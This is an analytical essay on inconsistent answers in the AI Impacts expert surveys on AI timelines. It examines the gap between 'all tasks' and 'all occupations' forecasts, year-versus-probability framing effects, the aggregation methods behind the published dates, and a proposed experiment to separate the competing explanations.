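# Inconsistent answers in surveys of AI researchers, and whether they justify discounting the forecasts

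## The surveys and how they produce a date

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines will outperform people at everything. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 when the question was about all tasks, and by 2116 when it was about all occupations.

The survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at the main AI conferences. Its all-tasks date is often cited. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still gives 2047 as the researchers' estimate, though it lists sensitivity to wording among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The all-occupations date is much less well known. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found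 seven that quoted either date. Six gave only the all-tasks date, and one gave both.

Critics see two dates 69 years apart, 2047 and 2116, for what looks like one event, and conclude that the researchers have no stable forecast. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, partly agree, writing in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". How much the inconsistency should reduce the respondents' credibility depends partly on how the two dates were produced, since nobody in the survey had to write down either one.

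### The waves

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first wave in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded in May and June 2016. The second wave, in the summer of 2022, drew on the same two conferences (NIPS had been renamed NeurIPS) and had 738 respondents. For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the journal JMLR, which brought the invitations to around 20,000 and the respondents to 2,778. Respondents from the added venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

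The questions barely changed between waves, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the dates are comparable over time. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 wave, 2060 in the 2022 wave and 2047 in the 2023 wave.

AI Impacts has also published a fourth wave, fielded in 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The years 2047 and 2116 are therefore what researchers expected in October 2023. They cannot safely be read as current opinion, because the forecast shifted by thirteen years between two consecutive waves. The argument about inconsistency still centres on these figures, and Adamczewski's reanalysis uses the answers that produced them.

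Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, describes the procedure in an online explainer, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). The team emails every author it can find an address for, offers payment (about $50 in 2023) and keeps the invitation vague. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". Before sending out the questions, the team had test respondents talk aloud while answering, to learn how they understood the wording.

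The survey has far more questions than one person would answer, so a computer assigns them at random. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for all tasks and 774 for all occupations. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should hold nearly the same views on average, so when their answers differ by decades, the cause is what they were shown rather than who they are.

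### The two milestones

The all-tasks milestone is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2016 team deliberately made this definition stricter than the one in an earlier expert survey, which required only that a machine could carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. Dates from the older survey should therefore be earlier, other things being equal.

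The all-occupations milestone is full automation of labor, or FAOL. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. The definition requires only that such machines "could be built", not that they already exist.

In the 2022 and 2023 waves, both definitions exclude work for which being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." A hospital that keeps its surgeons because patients prefer them or the law requires it therefore does not delay either milestone. For surgery, the test is whether a machine could do it better and for less money. A respondent who overlooks this instruction and estimates when the last surgeon will retire is answering a different question, and will give a much later date.

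### From three answers to a curve

For each milestone, respondents give three numbers rather than a full probability curve. The survey randomly assigns each respondent one of two question formats and uses it throughout. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until the milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability of reaching the milestone within each of three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for all tasks; 10, 20 and 50 for all occupations).

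Suppose a respondent in the 2023 wave gets the fixed-probabilities framing for all tasks and answers 10 years, 25 years and 60 years. She is giving a 10% chance by 2033, 50% by 2048 and 90% by 2083. These are three points on a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year.

Her answers don't give a probability for 2040. They also can't be combined directly with those of a colleague who got the other format, because she gave years and the colleague gave percentages. Fitting a full curve to each person's answers solves both problems. It also lets analysts compare survey waves, since "in 20 years" means a different calendar year in each. AI Impacts has always used the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero, climbs, and flattens out towards 100%. Its form depends on two numbers, a shape *k* and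 a scale *θ*, and the probability that the wait ends around *t* years from now is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × *e*^(−*t*/*θ*). The software searches for the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve's probabilities.

For the invented respondent, the best-fitting gamma curve has a shape of about 2.3 and a scale of about 13 years. At her three dates, it gives probabilities of roughly 12%, 48% and 92%, compared with the 10%, 50% and 90% she had said. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three.

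The last step combines everybody. For each future year, the analysts read the probability off every respondent's curve and take the plain average:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)] / *n*

Here *Fᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i*'s fitted curve gives for year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents. The average of these probabilities is the aggregate forecast, and the headline date is the year in which it passes 50%. The 2047 date comes from averaging 1,714 fitted curves in this way.

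Averaging the years that people named would give absurd results. Among respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few people typed enormous numbers. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem because each answer counts as a probability between 0% and 100%.

### Does the processing make the date?

Many steps separate the numbers respondents typed from the published year, so a sceptic might suspect that the analysts' choices produced the result. Adamczewski reprocessed the 2023 answers to test this.

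The gamma curves fitted a sizeable minority of respondents' answers poorly. When a curve could not match all three points, the fitting rule tended to match two and miss the third, always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent put 90% on the milestone arriving within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This happened because the rule treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although it changes the odds far more at 99%. Adamczewski tried a rule that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily (log loss), then other textbook curves, and finally flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. The aggregate forecast hardly changed each time. This may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why so many visible misfits had so little effect.

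The way of combining respondents makes a large difference. Instead of averaging the probabilities for a given year, one can line them up from lowest to highest and take the middle one, the median. Suppose the invented respondent has four colleagues, and their curves stand as follows:

| Respondent | Chance by 2048 | Chance by 2083 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented respondent | 48% | 92% |
| Colleague 1 | 1% | 10% |
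| Colleague 2 | 5% | 70% |
| Colleague 3 | 15% | 95% |
| Colleague 4 | 90% | 100% |
| Mean of the five | 32% | 73% |
| Median of the five | 15% | 92% |

One confident respondent raises the mean far above the median in 2048, and one doubtful respondent lowers it far below the median by 2083. The median curve therefore starts lower, climbs more steeply and ends higher than the mean curve.

Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for FAOL and for each of the four single occupations in the survey, most strongly for FAOL. Among respondents who gave a probability of FAOL within 50 years, the mean was 25% and the median was 10%. The fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average close to 50% reflects disagreement among researchers more than widespread uncertainty. Because the doubters also hold down the mean, the averaged curve in Adamczewski's recalculation does not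 reach 80% for FAOL until 2843.

Of the two methods, Adamczewski prefers the median, though with very low confidence that it is better. The main reason is that it gives the same answer whether one takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. Specialists in combining forecasts often recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more influence to people with extreme views. If two forecasters say 1% and 10%, the plain average is 5.5%. If the first forecaster instead says 0.1%, a tenth of the original probability, the plain average only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This third method works poorly on the ESPAI data because many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the whole result to that extreme. Adamczewski capped extreme answers to avoid this, and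 found that the plain average behaves roughly as if answers had been capped at 10% and 90%, which is a heavy correction for a survey that asks people for their 10% and 90% years.

None of this explains the gap between 2047 and 2116. The choice between mean and median mostly changes the early and late parts of the curve, and Adamczewski reports that the year of a 50% chance for each milestone is very similar under both methods. The gap also appears in the raw answers. Respondents asked to name the year of a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. Adamczewski's own summary curve, which reaches 50% in 2073, merges the two milestones by pooling the conflicting answers without reconciling them.

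The published charts can also mislead readers about how much researchers agree. The shaded band around the aggregate forecast is a 95% confidence interval for the average, so it shows how far the average might have moved with a different sample of researchers. It is narrow because well over a thousand people responded. Individual opinions vary far more. On the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%, and a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart. The published band got thinner between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and Sandkühler's team attribute this to the larger sample, not to growing agreement.

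### Framing effects, coherence and calibration

Arguments about the survey tend to run together three different properties of a forecast.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format when the thing asked about is the same. Patients show a framing effect if they accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate but refuse the same operation described as having a 10% death rate. The two ESPAI answer formats are a clear example because they sample the same curve at different points. The 2016 team called them "logically equivalent" and found that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. The gap between 2047 and 2116 is a framing effect only if all tasks and all occupations are the same milestone.

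A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Someone who gives a 30% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050 is incoherent, because anything that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. In ESPAI each person sees only one answer format, so a difference between formats shows that the group's answers are incoherent, but not that any particular researcher would have given contradictory answers to both.

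Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events and about 70 of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at 70%.

Coherence is a weaker sign of calibration than it seems, but it is an appealing stand-in because it can be checked as soon as the answers arrive. Checking calibration means waiting for events, which for HLMI may take decades. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and badly wrong, for instance by putting 99% on HLMI by 2025 and 99.5% by 2030. A group whose answers shift with the wording may still be close to the truth under one of the wordings, although the inconsistency doesn't show which. But two incompatible answers to the same question can't both be right, so if 2047 and 2116 answer the same question, at least one of them is wrong, which is a real problem for the forecasts.

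### What "discounting" can mean

People who say the researchers' forecasts should be discounted may mean any of three adjustments, which can shift the forecasts in opposite directions.

The most obvious response to the inconsistent answers is to give the survey's date of 2047 less weight, which moves readers back towards the date they would have guessed without it. A reader who would have guessed 2080 ends up at about 2064 if she gives the survey the same weight as her own guess, and at about 2072 if she gives it only a quarter of the total weight. A reader who would have guessed 2035 ends up at 2041 with equal weights and at 2038 with a quarter. Distrust of the survey's date is therefore not in itself a reason to expect a later one.

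Someone who thinks the researchers are overconfident could also keep the middle of the forecast at 2047 and widen the range around it. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the published all-tasks curve, the probability reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, so widening would move the first date earlier and the second later. That raises the probability of very early arrival, which is seldom what people intend when they call a forecast unreliable. The aggregate curve already includes some widening, because averaging the respondents' curves carries their disagreement into the result, and it is wider than the median curve.

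The third possible adjustment is to shift weight to another group, such as superforecasters, who are selected for their strong record in forecasting tournaments. Unlike the other two adjustments, this one requires comparing the groups. The researchers' inconsistency is a reason to prefer superforecasters only if superforecasters' dates move less when the wording changes.

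## Decades between "all tasks" and "all occupations"

Because ESPAI assigns its questions at random, comparing the people who dated HLMI with those who dated FAOL amounts to an experiment on wording. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and FAOL came out decades later each time. Grace and colleagues report these aggregate forecasts:

| Wave | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | Answers on HLMI | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Answers on FAOL | Gap at 50% |
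|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 259 | 2036 | 2138 | 97 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 461 | 2050 | 2164 | 202 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2037 | 2116 | 774 | 69 years |

The 2016 counts include answers the team later removed as invalid. The text of the same paper also gives the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2136, but 2138 is the better figure. In the original write-up, Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of FAOL within 122 years of 2016, or by 2138. Their abstract rounds this to 120 years, which is probably where 2136 comes from.

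The gap in years was smallest in 2023, but only because both waits had become shorter. Counted from the date of the survey, the wait for FAOL was 2.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2016 and nearly four times in both later waves. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later, although some of that may be noise because the FAOL question got only 97 and 202 answers in those surveys.

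The gap also appears in different parts of the field. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put them 74 and 169 years away.

In the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, the gap appears at every point that people were asked about:

| Question | Median answer, HLMI | Median answer, FAOL |
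|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The typical HLMI respondent's date for a 90% chance was 20 years earlier than the typical FAOL respondent's date for a 50% chance. In the last row, the FAOL group was asked about a period ten years longer but gave a fifth of the HLMI group's probability.

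The year 2116 is much less certain than the existence of a large gap. Half of the FAOL group gave probabilities only for periods of up to 50 years, so for them the fitted curve is an extrapolation after 2073. The curve also ends at 100%, which excludes the possibility that FAOL will never happen. It would be unwise to rely on the exact figure of 69 years, but the large difference at 20 years involves no extrapolation.

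### Why the order is surprising

If anything, FAOL should come first. Take a surgeon's job, and suppose it consists of diagnosing, operating, writing notes, talking to families and so on. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do all of these, and the surgeon is fully automatable. The same goes for every other occupation. HLMI therefore brings FAOL with it, and since an event can't be more likely than something it implies,

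*P*(FAOL by year *t*) ≥ *P*(HLMI by year *t*)

for every year *t*. FAOL could arrive earlier than HLMI, if the last task to fall is one that no occupation needs. It could not arrive later. The definitions push the same way, because FAOL requires only that suitable machines could be built.

The 2016 team called the two questions "logically similar". Grace and colleagues are a little more careful in the 2025 paper, saying that achieving HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close.

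Defending the respondents requires denying a step in this argument. One option is to deny that a job is nothing more than its tasks. A head nurse also notices what needs doing, decides what can wait and answers for the result, and these aren't obviously "tasks" in the ordinary sense. Another option is to deny that machines that beat humans at every task would also beat them at whole jobs. A thousand specialised machines might each beat a human at one task, yet combining them to do a nurse's job could cost more than employing the nurse.

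Both objections depend on reading "task" narrowly. Human workers decide what can wait and coordinate specialists, so "every task" literally includes both activities. The defence is therefore a testable claim about how respondents understood "task".

A third objection is that the two questions came with different assumptions, in which case the inequality doesn't apply to the published numbers. This is logically sound, but it explains the gap only if the different assumptions could shift the forecasts by decades.

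### What the gap implies about individuals

Nobody gave a date for both milestones, so the inconsistency is between two groups of respondents. But because respondents were assigned to the groups at random, we can roughly estimate how many would have put the milestones in the wrong order if asked about both.

Among respondents who named years, half of the HLMI group put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, but only about 15% of the FAOL group gave a date that early for FAOL. Respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so about half of the FAOL group would presumably also have said 20 years or less if asked about HLMI. Even if that half includes everyone who gave such an early date for FAOL, about 35% of researchers would still put the 50% date for HLMI within 20 years and the one for FAOL later.

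So at least about a third of the field, and possibly far more, would have put the milestones in the order that the argument rules out if they answered each question without having seen the other. That doesn't mean a third would defend this order if shown both questions together, since many might notice the problem and change an answer. Nobody knows which answer they would change.

### Differences in the questions

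Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. They point to two differences between the question sets. One is an instruction that only the HLMI group saw, which AI Impacts worded as "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." A respondent who expects a world war could consistently give an early date for HLMI, because the instruction rules the war out, and a late date for FAOL, which has no such instruction.

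The trouble is the amount of disruption this requires. Let *q* be the probability that science escapes major disruption for the next 20 years. Then

*P*(FAOL within 20 years) ≥ *q* × *P*(HLMI within 20 years, given no disruption)

The average answers in 2023 were 12.3% for the left side and 34.7% for the HLMI probability on the right, so *q* can be at most about 35%. Respondents would on average have to put the chance of major disruption to science within two decades at about 65% or more, assuming that a person's views on disruption are unrelated to her views on AI. With the median answers of 2% and 30%, the figure rises to 93%.

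ESPAI asks about the worst disruption AI might cause, though not about disruption in general. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues report mean probabilities of 14% to 19%, depending on the wording, that AI leads to human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Wars and pandemics would add to that, but 65% is still much higher. The instruction may explain a few years of the gap.

The two questions also differed in what came just before them. The FAOL group first estimated when four occupations would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that they then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and estimated a date for that too, before answering the FAOL question. In 2016 the HLMI question came near the start of the survey, before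 the narrow tasks, so its respondents had not made such estimates first.

Ordinary anchoring, where people stick close to a number they have just used, doesn't obviously explain the late dates, because truck driving is an early anchor. The 2016 respondents expected it to be automated by 2027, and the 2023 respondents expected that in about 12 years. The last-occupation question is a more likely cause, since people have to think of the hardest case just before they date a milestone that depends on it.

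One piece of evidence suggests that FAOL answers follow the job people have just been thinking about. Between 2022 and 2023, among respondents who named years, the average wait for FAOL (with extreme answers trimmed) fell by about 38 years, and the wait for the self-chosen last occupation fell by about 32. The wait for HLMI fell by only 12, and the wait for truck drivers hardly changed. The margins of error are wide, however, and the fall for the last occupation could be anywhere from 5 to 59 years.

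If this explanation is right, the HLMI dates may be too early. Nobody asked that group to look for the hardest task, and people who have just thought hard about which occupation is hardest to automate are arguably better prepared to say when all occupations will be automated. But the occupation dates could instead be too late, because asking which job will be automated last may suggest to respondents that some job will take a very long time.

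### Feasibility, adoption and physical work

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues made two further suggestions, drawing on their experience of testing the questions. The journal version omits both.

The first possible explanation is that people read full automation of labor (FAOL) as a question about adoption, meaning when employers will have replaced everyone, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. This reading is somewhat understandable. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy, and the questionnaire that AI Impacts (2022) used for the second wave asks how likely it is that FAOL "will happen" within a given number of years. But in 2016, the question about the last occupation, immediately before FAOL, included the reminder "Remember to consider feasibility, not adoption."

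If respondents had been thinking about adoption throughout, they would probably have given late dates for all the occupations. The short waits they gave for truck drivers suggest they weren't. The misreading would then have to begin at the final question, and it would have to explain a 50-year gap between the median answers in 2023. Respondents would be picturing 50 years in which machines could do every job better and for less money while employers went on hiring people. Law, habit and trade unions might delay automation for a long time in some occupations, but it's hard to believe the typical respondent expected such a long delay.

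The second suggestion is that people think of tasks as mental and of occupations as partly physical. FAOL would then not be possible until robots had good hands. Thinking this way would be natural for machine-learning researchers, whose work is mostly on a screen.

The answers on single occupations count heavily against the explanation based on physical work. In 2023 respondents expected AI researchers to be fully automated later than surgeons. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Life, physical and social science had 77, healthcare 56, management 49, and the arts and media 39. People who thought dexterity was the bottleneck would have named manual jobs such as plumbing. Some respondents may well have left physical work out of "every task", but the jobs respondents consider hardest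 to automate are mostly desk jobs.

### What counts as a task

The AI researcher is the most revealing item in the survey because the respondents do this job themselves. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to replicate a published machine-learning study in 12 years. They expected that in 19 years it could take a one-sentence research question, run a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They expected HLMI, which covers every task, in 24 years, and full automation of the AI researcher's job even later.

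The gap is even wider in the 2016 answers. Estimates of when the job of AI researcher could be automated ranged from 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied, while the aggregate estimate for machines doing every task was 45 years.

Different standards justify part of this gap. A narrow task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year, and a paper only had to reach a certain standard. An occupation counts as automatable when machines do it better and more cheaply than people, which may take much longer. But HLMI is defined by the same stricter test, so the difference in standards can't explain why a single occupation is forecast to be automated later than every task.

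This comparison also narrows down the possible causes, because the wrong order appears for one ordinary job, before the survey mentions "full automation of labor". A good part of the inconsistency therefore concerns the difference between tasks and jobs in general. The simplest explanation is that respondents think of a task as short and well specified, like the examples in the survey, and of a job as also including vaguer work, such as choosing which problem to work on, dealing with colleagues, and noticing that a project has gone wrong.

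The HLMI group may also not have taken the word "every" literally. The date for every task is the date for the slowest task, but people who aren't prompted to look for the slowest may picture a typical one. Two other results in the survey suggest something like this.

In one example from mathematics, respondents put a 50% chance on AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, which is three years after their 50% date for HLMI. Taken literally, that would mean machines could beat human workers at everything, including mathematical research, and still need a few more years to solve such a problem. This is weak evidence of inconsistency by itself, because the difference is small and mostly different people answered the two questions. A defender can also reply that solving such a problem may be beyond human workers too, in which case HLMI doesn't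 require it.

The other comes from a question that mentions neither HLMI nor FAOL. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, for how long, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Dividing the time by the fraction gives a projection. A researcher with five years in speech recognition who thinks it has covered a quarter of the distance in that time gets 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 years. The median projection was 19 years.

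(In this example the 20 years include the five already spent, so the remaining wait is 15. The paper doesn't make clear whether the published figure has the elapsed years taken off. The method also assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and 17% thought it had been slower.)

Grace and colleagues observe that the median of 19 years for respondents' own fields is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. They add that it would be surprising if most people expected their own field to reach human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole. They are right about later dates, but their claim about earlier ones is doubtful. If the slowest field sets the date for AI as a whole, most fields should get there earlier, perhaps much earlier, so a median of 19 years is compatible with 93 for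 FAOL. The odd result is that HLMI comes only five years after the typical field, which makes sense if the HLMI group was thinking about typical tasks.

This affects how to report the survey. When Grace (2022) announced the first results of the second wave, Grace gave a headline figure of 37 years and admitted that it was "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers. Leaving them out introduces a bias only if both questions concern the same event. Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073 depends on the same assumption. If one group dated the automation of typical tasks and the other dated the automation of the last job, 2073 isn't a forecast of either event.

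### Inattention and reluctance

Respondents may also have skimmed the definitions and reacted to the names. "High-level machine intelligence" suggests a clever computer, while "full automation of labor" suggests a world without jobs. Skimming alone would scatter the answers, but the gap points the same way in three waves, so if skimming explains it, the names or something else must have pushed answers in that direction. This explanation is also hard to combine with the one based on the disruption instruction, which assumes that respondents read closely.

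Other respondents who think of AI as a tool under human direction might reject outright the idea of automating every occupation, because that includes managers, generals and heads of government. "Every task" also includes the decisions those leaders make, but less obviously.

The spread of answers gives this some support. In 2023, at least half of the FAOL respondents asked for probabilities put the chance within 10 years at exactly zero, and at least 15% put it at zero even within 50 years. For HLMI, the 15th-percentile answer was 10% within 40 years. The split into two camps that Adamczewski found in FAOL forecasts for late this century doesn't appear in HLMI forecasts for any date. So a sizeable group seems to reject the idea of FAOL, and the wording didn't simply delay everyone's forecast by the same amount.

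A flat refusal would produce this pattern, but so would thinking about adoption or believing that one occupation will not be automated for centuries. The 2022 questionnaire had optional boxes after the FAOL question where respondents could comment on how they had interpreted it and which considerations mattered to them. Those comments might distinguish the three explanations, but Grace and colleagues do not use them in discussing the gap.

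### How other surveys defined the milestone

Other surveys have asked researchers about milestones between the typical task and the last job, and their results help to show whether the word "every" affects the forecast dates. The computer scientist Toby Walsh polled 849 people in early 2017. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, he asked when a computer might be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts.

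Walsh's milestone is much easier than the one in the 2016 ESPAI. It requires machines to match a typical person at most professions, while the ESPAI milestone requires them to beat human workers at every task on both quality and price. By Grace and colleagues' own reasoning, Walsh's milestone should have received an earlier date, but his AI experts and the ESPAI respondents both gave 2061. Grace and colleagues described the two questions as almost identical and took the similar dates as a sign that their result was robust.

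That suggests the word "professions" doesn't push dates into the next century, so mentioning jobs doesn't always make researchers cautious. "Every task" also seems to have affected respondents much as "most professions" did. This comparison is less controlled than the one inside ESPAI, because the two surveys recruited different people and no one assigned them at random.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, using a definition based on the looser reading. Machines had to do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90%) better than the median person paid to do each one. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. AI Impacts cautions that much of the survey's data isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's because the definitions differ. Still, the date is within a year of what ESPAI respondents gave for every task in 2016 and 2022.

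In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people attending three AI conferences. The median forecast was 25 years until AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are currently paid to do, and 50 years until it could automate 99%. Researchers' answers do change when a question specifies how much must be automated, and they evidently believe that the last few per cent will take a long time. So researchers do, at least in part, expect a gap of some decades between automating nearly everything and automating the very last job. If this is the explanation, the mistake is to treat the ESPAI date for every task as if it covered the last few per cent.

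### An experiment that would separate the explanations

ESPAI's two questions differ in the name, the unit (tasks or occupations), the instruction about disruption and the questions that came before. Researchers could vary these separately in an experiment to find out which ones affect the answers.

| Change to the survey | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Give the disruption instruction to both groups, or to neither | The gap closes if expected disruption caused it |
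| Remove the occupation questions before FAOL, or have the HLMI group first name the hardest task | FAOL moves earlier, or HLMI moves later, if the preceding questions caused the gap |
| Ask when FAOL "will be possible" and check whether people understood | FAOL moves earlier if respondents were forecasting adoption |
| State that tasks include physical work and the open-ended parts of a job | HLMI moves later if respondents had read "task" narrowly |
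| Replace both names with a neutral label | The gap shrinks if people were reacting to the names |

The most informative change would be to ask each person both questions in random order. If people who see both definitions still put FAOL decades after HLMI, they reject the argument that HLMI implies FAOL, and one could ask them why. If they bring the two dates together, the interpretation depends on which date moves. Suppose people asked about HLMI first say 20 years for both, while those asked about FAOL first say 70 for both. Then the first question determines both answers, and neither number reflects a settled view. If both groups instead give about 70 years for both, the original HLMI answers were careless.

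There are enough respondents for this. The 2023 wave collected 2,488 usable forecasts for the two milestones together. Switching each of three of these changes on or off at random would create eight versions of the survey. Each version would have about 310 people, three times as many as answered the FAOL question in all of 2016.

The published papers on the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves report no test of this kind. One useful check needs no new survey. Everyone in the FAOL group gave dates for five occupations and then for all occupations, so no one's date for all occupations should be earlier than their latest date for any of the five. The anonymised 2023 answers are public, so anyone could count how many people broke this rule.

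AI Impacts has left the questions unchanged partly so that each wave can be compared with the last. It has even kept a known mistake from the first survey, which is why the longest period asked about is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. It could test changes and still keep the waves comparable by randomly assigning some respondents the new wording and others the original.

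## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Respondents may have had reasons to date "all tasks" and "all occupations" differently. That defence doesn't apply to the survey's other randomised experiment, which keeps the milestone the same and changes only the form of the answer. In 2023, half the respondents named years (the fixed-probabilities framing) and half gave probabilities (the fixed-years framing). Grace and colleagues report that the aggregate forecast reached 50% after 17 years among the 875 people who named years, and after 34 years among the 837 who gave probabilities.

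Those waits, counted from 2023, end in 2040 and 2057. AI Impacts pooled the two groups to get its published date of 2047. If it had used only one of the formats, the same researchers with the same opinions would have produced a headline date seven years earlier or ten years later.

### Two questions about one curve

Both groups read the same definition of HLMI and the same instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The formats differ only in which half of the answer the survey supplies. Write *F*(*t*) for a person's probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years. The fixed-years framing supplies *t* = 20 and asks for *F*(20). The fixed-probabilities framing supplies 50% and asks for the *t* at which *F*(*t*) gets there. For any one person,

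*F*(20) ≥ 50% exactly when the 50% date is at most 20 years away.

If the typical person's 50% date is 20 years away, the typical probability for 20 years should be 50%. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, the median 50% date was 20 years away, but the median probability was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. This comparison uses no fitted curves, so the analysts' processing can't have caused the gap. Each group had more than 800 people, so chance is unlikely to explain it either.

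The same thing happens with a much more ordinary milestone. Adamczewski's example is the job of retail salesperson, one of the four occupations in the survey. Among people who had to give a probability, the median answer for 2043 was 50%. Among people who had to give the year when the probability would reach 50%, 2043 was the 85th percentile, so no more than 15% of them named a later date.

These two groups can't be reporting the same opinions. A quarter of the people who gave probabilities put the chance by 2043 at 30% or less, so at least a quarter of them must think the chance will reach 50% only after 2043. At most 15% of the people who named years put it that late. The answers for later dates also conflict. The median probability for 2073 was 90%, but at least 85% of the people asked when the chance would reach 90% named a year before 2073.

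Retail work is familiar, and most respondents expected its automation to become feasible within a few decades. The inconsistency therefore doesn't arise only when people have to imagine machines that outdo humans at everything.

A factor of two is large, but it is smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations and smaller than the disagreement among researchers. In the group that named years, the middle 70% of answers for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 7 to 50 years away. When researchers disagree, some of them may still be right, but here the same population gives two dates for one event depending on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects like this are evidence against the accuracy of even the averaged forecasts.

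### The same effect in other surveys

The framing effect was already present in the 2016 wave, where Grace and colleagues saw it in every prediction question and in their pilot studies. They estimated its size for HLMI by regressing the logarithm of each respondent's wait until a 50% chance of HLMI, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and undergraduate region. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.34, which corresponds to a wait about 29% shorter (*e*^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71), though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 49%. Region made a much larger difference, with respondents who had North American undergraduate degrees giving waits nearly three times as long as those with Asian degrees.

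*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect in a 2019 survey that used a looser milestone and asked about 10, 20 and 50 years. Asking for years at fixed probabilities, rather than probabilities at fixed years, shortened the predicted wait by 57%. In a model with only personal characteristics, an Asian undergraduate degree was associated with a 49% shorter wait than a North American one. Once the model also included features of the survey, the answer format was the only significant predictor.

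In the 2022 ESPAI wave, the fixed-years answers again implied systematically later dates than the fixed-probability answers. The difference has been in the same direction in all four surveys, across two definitions of the milestone.

Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, also gave later forecasts when they had to supply the probability, according to AI Impacts (2017). The team had tried out questions on them while preparing the 2016 survey. AI Impacts describes the combined evidence from workers and experts as modest, but that evidence does suggest that technical training doesn't remove the effect, so the effect alone is no reason to prefer a layperson's forecast to a researcher's.

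### Possible causes

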